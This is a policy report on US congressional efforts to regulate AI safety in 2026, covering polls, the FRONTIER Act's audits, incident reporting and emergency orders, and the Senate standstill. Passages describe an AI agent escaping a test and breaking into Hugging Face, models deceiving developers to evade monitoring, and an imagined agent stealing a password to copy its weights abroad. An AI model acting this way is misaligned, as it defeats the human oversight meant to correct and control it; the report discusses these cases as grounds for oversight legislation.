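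Concern about national security can lead a legislator to want the government to test AI models for dangerous abilities, or to want American companies to build better models faster. Nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would attack the United States with AI within 20 years, according to a Gallup poll reported in Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm.

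Consumer protection has support in both parties, especially on privacy. Of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about in its two 2026 surveys, people were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans expected harm. States' rights motivate voters less than the arguments in Washington might suggest. In each party, 15% wanted the states to lead on AI regulation, although more Republicans than Democrats were unsure.

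These polls provide little evidence about how religion affects people's views on AI. Annenberg reports its answers by party, age and AI use but not by religion. The Institute for Family Studies asked about family life, which many nonreligious people also care about.

People with different motives can agree that AI should be tested, but their differences become a problem when someone has to write the test. A parent worried about chatbots wants it to cover conversations with teenagers, while a former intelligence officer may want it to cover biological weapons. Each could support "AI safety testing" and be disappointed by the resulting law.

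### The case against new rules

Republican sceptics argue that the United States is in a race with China, and that an American law would bind American developers while their Chinese competitors carried on. If China took the lead, they say, the United States could end up less safe and have less say over how anyone builds advanced AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 warned that regulation would keep the country from dominating the field, and Trump has opposed slowing development for the same reason. Other objections are domestic. When Illinois considered making some employers report data on AI-assisted hiring, opponents objected to the burden on small businesses, even though the proposal had no enforcement mechanism.

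In the CBS News poll, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. But when voters had to choose in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China.

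These answers do not prove that voters would accept a visible Chinese lead, because survey respondents give up nothing by choosing safety. They do suggest that few voters oppose regulation outright. In Annenberg's summer survey, only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats thought the government had done too much. Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the AI Action Plan, told Politico's *Poll* (2026) that Republican voters generally do not believe that no regulation is best.

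Democratic sceptics tend to distrust the regulator or doubt that the rules are strong enough. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the parties' positions had reversed by February 2026, with Democrats less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. The most likely reason is that the Trump administration would be doing the regulating. A Democrat might reasonably ask why Congress should give new powers over AI companies to an administration that wants those companies to police themselves.

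A weak law can also do harm if it makes a risky practice look approved. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, raised this objection to a state law that only required employers to tell job applicants about their use of AI. A Democrat who applied the same reasoning to frontier models could vote against a compromise for being too weak, alongside Republicans who considered it too strict.

### Do voters follow their party?

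If leaders of one party turned firmly against AI safety, their voters might follow. The best test is an experiment in which researchers tell randomly chosen participants which party supports a proposal, then compare their answers with everyone else's.

Ma and Miles (2025) ran two such experiments on a hypothetical trade agreement. People who learned that their own party opposed it, or that the other party supported it, became significantly less supportive. The effect may differ in size for AI, which is a newer political subject than trade. It could be larger, because many people have not yet formed firm opinions about AI.

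Another experiment, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, does concern AI and was scheduled to end on 1 November 2026. Researchers planned to have participants reflect on different parts of their identity, then say which policies they supported and how they would divide $100 between four organisations. The registration gives no results, and the experiment varies people's sense of identity rather than a party's position.

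Trends over time offer weaker evidence. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be worried about AI, but by June 2025, five months after Trump returned to office, members of both parties were equally likely to be worried. The parties' views of AI companies diverged over roughly the same period. Party loyalty would explain both changes, but so would the friendlier relationship between Trump and technology executives, which gave Democrats a separate reason to become warier.

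The 2026 polls show no consistent trend among Republicans. In YouGov's early summer poll, 66% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half in AP-NORC's September poll, but the two organisations use different methods. Annenberg, which mostly interviewed the same people twice, found that the share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little rose from 53% in the spring to 58% in the summer. That rise is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that Republicans were following the president away from regulation.

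### What happens when a bill gets specific

There is little evidence on legislators themselves. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices (about 2%) replied. The replies came before ChatGPT and concerned AI in general, so they are at best a rough guide to how Congress thinks about catastrophic risk now.

The two parties mostly agreed about AI's risks but differed on how the government should respond. Across the sample, 65% thought it better to start regulating than to wait, with no significant difference between parties. AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. However, 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight, and their support for giving the government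 more staff and expertise on AI was about 31 percentage points lower than Democrats'.

Jacobson and colleagues then followed AI bills through three state legislatures and found a similar pattern:

- **Idaho, 2019.** A bill on software that assesses defendants before trial ran into opposition because it required proof that the software was free from bias. Its supporters dropped that requirement and kept one for public access to information about the software. The Republican-dominated legislature then passed it unanimously.
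- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021.** Both parties backed a law requiring employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to review their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that made some employers report applicants' race.
- **Colorado, 2021.** A bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, with insurers on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other.
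- **Colorado, 2022.** Limits on facial recognition won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses testified against it.

The paper concludes that legislators cooperate more easily when AI seems to create a new problem, such as software that nobody can inspect, than when it revives an old dispute, such as the one over racial discrimination. It also warns that agreement on weak rules may be a "pseudo-consensus" that will not last once legislators consider stronger ones. The paper covers only bills that became law, none of which dealt with catastrophic risk.

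The survey's findings are partly encouraging for AI safety, because loss of control over AI is a new problem that neither party has claimed as its issue. But many of the proposed remedies, such as mandatory audits and emergency powers to halt a model, are the kind of firm regulation that Republican legislators in the survey liked least.

Voters seem more open to a federal AI regulator than legislators are. In the Maryland survey, 79% of Republicans supported a new federal agency with power to enforce AI rules. However, the question did not include a budget or a penalty, and a bill needs both. It is also unclear whether Republican voters would punish a member of Congress who voted against the agency, since they may care more about other issues.

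The FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, agree that Congress should regulate frontier developers but are divided over the terms. They agreed on the original text, but Trahan's reported rewrite would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

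More disputes like this are likely in January. Congress has not settled whether federal rules should override state ones, as the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December. In the same article, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the legislative framework that the White House published in March. According to the article, the framework covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and public education about AI. A deal on those subjects could win votes from both parties without addressing catastrophic risk.

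## Who in Congress works on AI safety across party lines, and what would their bills do?

In 2026 at least 12 House Republicans joined Democrats on an AI safety bill, letter or caucus, and Josh Hawley did the same in the Senate. Their most detailed proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would make large AI developers publish safety plans and hire outside auditors, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that threatened a catastrophe. The other bipartisan bills are narrower and deal with government testing, shutdown switches or liability for harm.

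### The members and their committees

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House task force, wrote the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other original sponsors: Republicans Erin Houchin of Indiana and Scott Franklin of Florida, and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, has done much of the organising outside that bill. He led a letter to House leaders in September and helped found a caucus in November.

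A member's committee matters because its chair decides whether a bill gets a markup. Five committees are especially important for AI safety:

| Committee | Relevant subjects | Connection to AI safety bills |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Interstate commerce, consumer protection | Main committee for the FRONTIER Act |
| House Science, Space and Technology | Civilian research, technical standards | Also received the FRONTIER Act; Obernolte chairs its research subcommittee |
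| Senate Commerce | Interstate commerce, technical standards | Received the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill; Ted Cruz is its chair |
| House Judiciary and Senate Judiciary | Courts, crime, legal liability | Would receive notice of emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act |

Democrats will chair all five from January. Zoe Lofgren of California was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee at the start of 2026, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). That position would normally put her in line to lead the committee. She is also a founding member of the new caucus. Cruz will no longer chair Senate Commerce, so Hawley and Blumenthal can take a reintroduced bill to a Democratic chair.

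A new AI committee could take over some of this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled one out as of October. But incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it in November to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

### The letter of 15 September

Ten House members, three Republicans and seven Democrats, wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and to Jeffries during the alarm of September 2026. The Republicans were Obernolte, Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. The Democrats were Beyer, Trahan, Ted Lieu, Sara Jacobs of California, Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Veronica Escobar of Texas.

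A bipartisan coalition of members wrote to House leaders asking them to take up legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency immediately, with a focus on threats to critical infrastructure and the financial system, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports. The members pointed to dozens of existing bipartisan bills rather than one, which made the letter easier to sign but gave the leaders nothing specific to schedule.

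The letter's best evidence was that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face. The members concluded that Congress could not rely on companies' own testing or on the incidents they chose to disclose.

The two leaders had already taken opposite positions that week. Johnson wanted the companies to slow down voluntarily if they thought it necessary, and said a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its edge over China. Jeffries called for "decisive congressional action immediately". However, WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait, since they expected to control at least one chamber in January. Johnson then cancelled that Thursday's votes, and the House left for its pre-election recess a day early.

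### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November Beyer, the California Democrat George Whitesides and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran announced the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 founding members in addition to the three co-chairs. Eight of the 29 are Republicans, and three of those eight, Mike Kennedy, Celeste Maloy and Blake Moore, represent Utah.

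The caucus plans to write AI safety bills, endorse existing bipartisan ones and connect congressional offices with outside experts. It also wants to give a say on AI to members who do not sit on the committees that control the bills. Its most unusual task is to bring in developers, technical experts and government officials to brief members and staff when an AI system causes serious trouble. Lau and colleagues add that the caucus would use members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened.

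This could keep Congress from having to learn about an incident mainly from the news or the company responsible. But a caucus can't force anyone to hand over documents or testify, so a developer could decline to come or leave out the most embarrassing details. Committees can issue subpoenas, and Hawley was already leading a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face break-in by mid-September.

The caucus also includes sponsors of competing bills. Obernolte and Trahan are both members, but on the day the caucus launched, Trahan published a revision of the FRONTIER Act that Obernolte had not agreed to. Lieu and Moran want a kill switch, Josh Gottheimer sponsors the Stop Rogue AI Act, and Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer have outlined the SAFE AI Act. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to ban superintelligence, while Whitesides rejected the "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI altogether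 at the launch.

These members could support several of the bills, because a kill switch and an audit do not conflict. The ban is harder for them to support because it has no Republican sponsor, and the caucus has promised to endorse bipartisan bills.

Twelve House Republicans have joined the caucus, signed the letter, or been original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act or the Stop Rogue AI Act. Even if all 12 return in January and vote for the same bill, that would still be 18 short of the 30 Republican votes needed to override a veto.

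### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The House bill covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The developer's duties increase with its size, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents |
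| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the Commerce Department; have a compliance audit each year; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Have a licensed organisation assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

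Each larger class also has the duties of the smaller ones.

The report on a new model must describe the model's intended uses, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part in them. The developer must publish the report no later than the model's release and may not knowingly make false or misleading statements in it. The developer can remove trade secrets and security details from the public version but must send the Commerce Department a complete copy.

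A large developer's framework is a written plan for managing catastrophic risk. It sets out which capabilities would count as dangerous, how the developer tests for them, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The developer must publish the plan and follow it. It must also send the government a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

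The rules on internal use matter because developers can lose control of a model before releasing it. Whitesides' office describes the agent that broke into Hugging Face as experimental, and it escaped during a test. A law that covered only released models might not apply to a similar case.

A developer with almost no sales would have far fewer obligations. Even if it spent $20 billion on AI, it would not count as large, because the bill requires both high revenue and high spending. If it released nothing, it would not have to provide model reports. Its main duty would be to report serious incidents, though the Commerce Secretary could order it to stop.

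A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license the assessors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, and the bill does not require Senate confirmation. Registration fees would pay for the register. The bill provides no money for the Under Secretary's other work, so Congress would have to fund it separately.

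### Audits

The bill creates two kinds of outside examination. The first is a yearly compliance audit, in which a third party checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to staff, records and systems. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

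A developer could pass this audit with a weak framework, as long as it met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements and kept its promises. For the very large developers, the bill therefore adds an assessment of whether the safeguards are good enough. At least every six months, a licensed "independent verification organization" would assess them and report to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the organisation would have another seven to judge whether the fixes are adequate.

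The hardest part would be deciding which safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so an assessor might approve the model if its expected benefits were worth $15 billion.

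One argument for this test is that almost any powerful technology carries some risk, so a zero-risk standard would amount to a ban. But nobody can measure the probability of a new kind of catastrophe well, and the developer knows more than anyone else about the benefits it expects. The company and its customers would also receive many of those benefits, while a catastrophe could harm people who had never used the model.

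The assessors would have some reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke an organisation's licence if the models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. However, the bill protects licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a careless assessor could lose its licence but would not have to compensate them. Few organisations might accept the work without this protection, since a single mistake could bankrupt them.

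There might also be too few assessors at first. Developers' duty to hire one would begin up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses an organisation that can take on a client. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days that the bill allows and the first licence followed immediately, the duty could begin as late as about a year and a half after enactment. If nobody qualified for a licence, it would never begin. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether enough organisations exist and whether they are independent of the industry.

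WYSO reported in September that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently backed some role for independent watchdogs. That makes it easier to reach a deal on audits than on licensing models before release, although a company that supports audits may still fight over who sees the results.

### Incident reports

A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them
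- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of the model
- the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The developer must report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering the incident. Members of the public can also submit reports, so an employee or outside researcher can tell the government about an incident that a company has missed or concealed.

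The reports would be confidential, though state attorneys general could choose to receive them. Congress would get a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, starting by January 2028. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it could also keep other developers from learning about a specific failure in time to prevent a similar one.

The reporting deadlines don't address the problem in the September letter, because the bill sets no deadline for detecting an incident. OpenAI took about a week to find out about the Hugging Face break-in, and its 72 hours to report it would have started only then. The risk summaries and audits could push companies to monitor their systems better.

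### Emergency orders and penalties

The bill's strongest provision would let the Commerce Secretary halt or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
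2. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule on the request within 30 days of receiving it.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force, with a written account of the facts and reasons.
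4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but must make a new finding each time.

An order can be narrow. For example, the Secretary could leave a model on the market but forbid its use for certain tasks or by certain customers. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on the model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

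A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The case would then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Filing a lawsuit would not suspend the order.

A developer could therefore lose the use of its main product for more than a month before a judge considered the evidence. The Secretary would also oversee the hearing on the order, or choose the officer who conducted it. A Republican who distrusts regulators could worry that the Secretary would use the power to punish a disfavoured company. The bill's defenders could answer that a court case might take longer than the emergency, and that the 45-day limit and the duty to notify Congress within three days would discourage abuse.

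Democrats could instead worry that the Secretary would never use the power. A Commerce Secretary who shared President Trump's doubts about AI risk might reject a technical expert's warning. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement to issue or refuse an order.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised orders under other laws, but it would leave the government without an alternative if the procedure proved too slow.

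The penalties depend on the duty:

| Violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Failing to register, or filing false information in the registration | $10,000 a day |
| Breaking the rules on reports, frameworks, audits or outside assessments | $1 million per violation, per day |
| Disobeying an emergency order | $10 million per violation, per day |
| Wilfully disobeying an emergency order | $1 million fine per violation, ten years in prison, or both |

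At the maximum rate, a company that refused to publish a framework for a year would owe $365 million. Both the federal Justice Department and state attorneys general who had opted in could sue over the first two kinds of violation, but only the federal government could enforce an emergency order.

### From the June draft to the November revision

Obernolte and Trahan began with a much broader discussion draft in early June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which opened with a title on frontier models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft also included text from several earlier bipartisan bills on subjects such as cybersecurity, AI education, fraud, whistleblowers and the energy efficiency of data centres. One of those bills would have given the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI,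 a permanent basis in law.

The two sponsors argued in a Bloomberg Government opinion piece, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that AI policy could last only if both parties wrote it. They wanted a framework that would survive changes in Congress and the presidency.

People who wanted stronger rules immediately criticized the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall.

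Seven weeks after releasing the draft, the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which keeps to frontier models. They made three other important changes:

- **Coverage.** The draft had a revenue threshold of $500 million, which could have exempted a company that trained enormous models but sold little. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion and had published almost nothing about its work. The July bill closes the gap for incident reports but not for frameworks and audits, which still depend on revenue.
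- **Oversight.** In the draft, CAISI would have certified the organisations that checked developers, and large developers would have needed one both to verify compliance and to judge whether their plans were adequate, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The July bill gives the licensing to the new Under Secretary and reserves the judgment of adequacy for the very largest companies.
- **Whistleblowers.** The draft protected them, and the July bill does not. An employee can still report an incident confidentially, but the bill does not forbid the company from firing that person.

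A narrower bill gives opponents fewer provisions to attack and goes through fewer committees, but members who care mainly about AI education or fraud have less reason to support it.

The November revision, which adds audits for recursive self-improvement, is so far Trahan's alone. Trahan published a summary of the changes on 19 November, but the full text was still not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Because AI tools already write much of the leading developers' code, the text will have to distinguish ordinary programming help from the kind of self-improvement that needs an audit.

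Democrats could pass the revised bill in the House without Obernolte, but it would then reach the Senate without its best-known Republican supporter. It would also be much harder to present as the durable bipartisan policy that the two sponsors promised in June.

### The narrower bills

Several other members have each focused on one problem. The table compares their bipartisan proposals with the superintelligence ban that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders support.

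| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main aim | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI testing bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and assess the risk of serious incidents | Went to Senate Commerce; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Make developers build in a switch that people can use to shut a system down | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
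| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Respond to AI systems that launch cyberattacks without people noticing or intervening | Announced 9 September 2026 |
| AI agent liability bill | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Make companies liable when their AI agents hack someone | Proposed |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Announced 3 September 2026 |

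A testing law could reveal a danger before anyone was hurt, although its value would depend on how well the government's testers understood the newest models. Liability doesn't require a new team of government experts, because the people harmed can sue. It also gives companies a financial reason to find problems that no regulator has thought of. But it works poorly for the worst outcomes, since a catastrophe could cause far more damage than a company could pay for.

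The choice of agency also matters. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has staff used to classified work on catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department has CAISI and closer relations with the AI companies. One department could test models while the other supervises the developers, but the companies might then have to answer to both about the same model.

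A separate group of Senate negotiators has been discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### The case for and against a ban

Sanders and Casar's proposal would stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while the other proposals would let companies keep building more capable systems under supervision.

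The best argument for a ban is that supervision depends on people being able to correct their mistakes. Auditors can find weak safeguards and companies can repair them, but they may not get the chance if a system much more capable than its developers escapes their control. A ban also avoids the FRONTIER Act's difficult comparison of benefits with catastrophic risks.

Support for restricting AI crosses party lines. Steve Bannon, an adviser to President Trump, called for restrictions at the same Washington event as Sanders in September, though they spoke separately. The ban does not yet have a Republican sponsor.

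Critics, including Johnson in September, object that a ban would give China the lead. Supporters can answer that a superintelligent system nobody could control would endanger the United States whichever country built it, and that some country would have to act first to get an international agreement. Still, Congress would have to pass the ban before knowing whether such an agreement was possible.

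Such a ban would also be hard to write. Nobody has built a superintelligent system to use as an example, so legislators would need to ban something measurable, such as training above a certain amount of compute. A low limit would prohibit useful models that pose little danger. A high limit, like other fixed compute thresholds, could miss dangerous systems once better algorithms allowed developers to train them with less compute.

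### An imagined incident

Suppose a company large enough that all of the FRONTIER Act's duties apply to it is using a new model internally to write software. One of its AI agents finds an employee's password and copies the model's weights to a rented server abroad. The company discovers this on the sixth day.

**Under the FRONTIER Act**, the company would have until the ninth day to report what happened, because both the copying of the weights and the loss of control count as incidents. The Under Secretary could order an extra outside assessment. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could also act without waiting for the referral.

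The Secretary would then have to decide whether the model posed a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that had copied itself to cheat on a test might not qualify, while one attacking hospitals probably would. If the Secretary issued a provisional order on day 10, the company would have to comply at once and would have until day 20 to request a hearing. If it waited until then and the Secretary took the full 30 days to rule, the ruling would come on day 50, leaving only five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

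The order would bind the company, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them on the forbidden activity. It would not clearly require an unrelated hosting company abroad to delete the copy, so the government might stop the model at its developer while the escaped copy kept running.

**Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill**, the Energy Department would have its best chance to help before the model escaped. If its staff had tested the model before the company deployed it, they might have found that it could steal passwords and copy itself, and the company could then have restricted its network access. The tests could miss these abilities if the model behaved well while under observation, or could come too late if the company started using it internally first. After the escape, the test results could still help officials judge how dangerous the copy was.

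**Under the AI Kill Switch Act**, the company would have a way to shut the model down on its own computers as soon as it discovered the theft, without waiting for a government order. The switch might not stop the copy abroad, because anyone who controls another computer can run the weights with software that leaves it out. It also wouldn't help during the first five days, when nobody at the company knew there was a reason to use it.

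## Why has Congress passed so little?

Congress has not passed a major AI safety law mainly because the senators who came closest to a deal could not agree on how strong the law should be, and because President Trump's opposition gave Republicans little reason to compromise. The election calendar also left the senators almost no time to settle their differences. Industry lobbying helped defeat a bill on chip exports in 2025, but its effect on safety bills is harder to trace.

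### The Senate talks of September 2026

The most promising talks were between Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader. The two Republicans helping to write the bill were also the ones best placed to stop it, because Thune decided which bills reached the Senate floor and Cruz chaired the committee that would consider this one.

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. They had not published a text, but aides and lobbyists described the main terms to Reuters. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harm. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Commerce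 Secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking these precautions and could send government auditors to test its products. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe.

Nobody outside the talks could say what would count as reasonable. One developer might test a model for a week before release and another for six months, and both could claim to have met the duty. Stan identified a dispute over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

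The negotiators had also not settled how much power the government would have to block a release, or exactly how the courts would be involved. They had to choose between acting quickly and letting a judge check the evidence first, the same choice that the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders raised. The bill would also override some state laws, which was another point of dispute.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, made her concerns public on 9 September. Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators were divided over how far to go, though their bill was still the most likely route to a law that year. The AI company leaders' appeals on 12 September briefly revived hopes, and Thune said he and Klobuchar had discussed a "path forward" that night.

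On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers of advanced models to install a kill switch that the companies would control. Unanimous consent lets the Senate skip most of its usual steps, but a single objection blocks it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported.

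Cruz and Klobuchar said the main talks were at a standstill by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said the two parties did not yet agree on the bill, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. In November, he spoke of finding common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress instead. On 4 December, the Associated Press still found no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final bill.

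### The calendar and the committees

Congress was short of time well before September. Asked in June whether Congress could pass an AI bill that year, Cantwell replied, "It's June," according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Many Democrats already preferred to wait until after the election. On the day of Kennedy's unsuccessful request, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted him as saying that an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too.

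Congress has passed so little partly by choice. A group of House Democrats led by Sam Liccardo of California asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session until it passed AI safeguards, and he declined. Don Beyer thought several bills, including one with a kill switch, already had enough support to pass. "It's very much a leadership issue," he said in AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026).

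A law on energy permits shows that Congress could still act quickly. Senators introduced it in September, and it won a procedural vote by 73 to 25 on 9 November, according to Crowell & Moring. The House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, with 46 Democrats in favour, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. Trump signed it two days later. Congress had argued about permits for years, so the negotiators had earlier debates to build on. But the AI negotiators had the same few weeks and no agreed text to bring to a vote.

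Congress also passed little in the three years before 2026, so the 2026 calendar cannot be the only reason. Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies, and a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has stalled repeatedly.

Competition between committees probably slowed the work. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill went to the Commerce Committee, whose chair, Cruz, was working on a different bill. Cruz had scheduled an AI markup before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Klobuchar led the talks for the Democrats, although Cantwell was the committee's senior Democrat and had her own views on what the law should contain.

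However, there is little direct evidence that this rivalry caused the standstill. Cruz blamed the lack of agreement between the parties, and he had a strong reason to want a bill that his own committee would handle.

### How strong should the law be?

The negotiators may have had different dangers in mind. Cruz wrote in September that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the greatest risks posed by AI models". A law confined to biological and nuclear threats might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which had alarmed many of their colleagues.

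Members of Congress also had to decide how much to trust AI companies. A duty of care sets a goal and lets each developer decide how to meet it, so it can still apply as the technology changes, but it gives officials little to check until something goes wrong. Mandatory government testing gives officials evidence before a release, but a slow test would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones.

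Disagreement over how strong a bill should be is the best-supported explanation for the standstill in the Senate, because a majority leader can bring a bill to the floor but cannot make senators accept its contents. That disagreement does not explain why Republican negotiators had so little reason to compromise with the Democrats.

### Trump, Johnson and the case against a new law

On 14 September Trump said that existing authorities were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters interpreted this as a sign that he would not sign new rules. He also dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Later that month he and the heads of six AI and technology companies signed a voluntary accord, and he has encouraged the industry to police itself.

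Johnson largely deferred to the White House. He wanted Trump to meet privately with the company leaders, and complained that legislatures reflexively turn to "red tape and hyper regulation".

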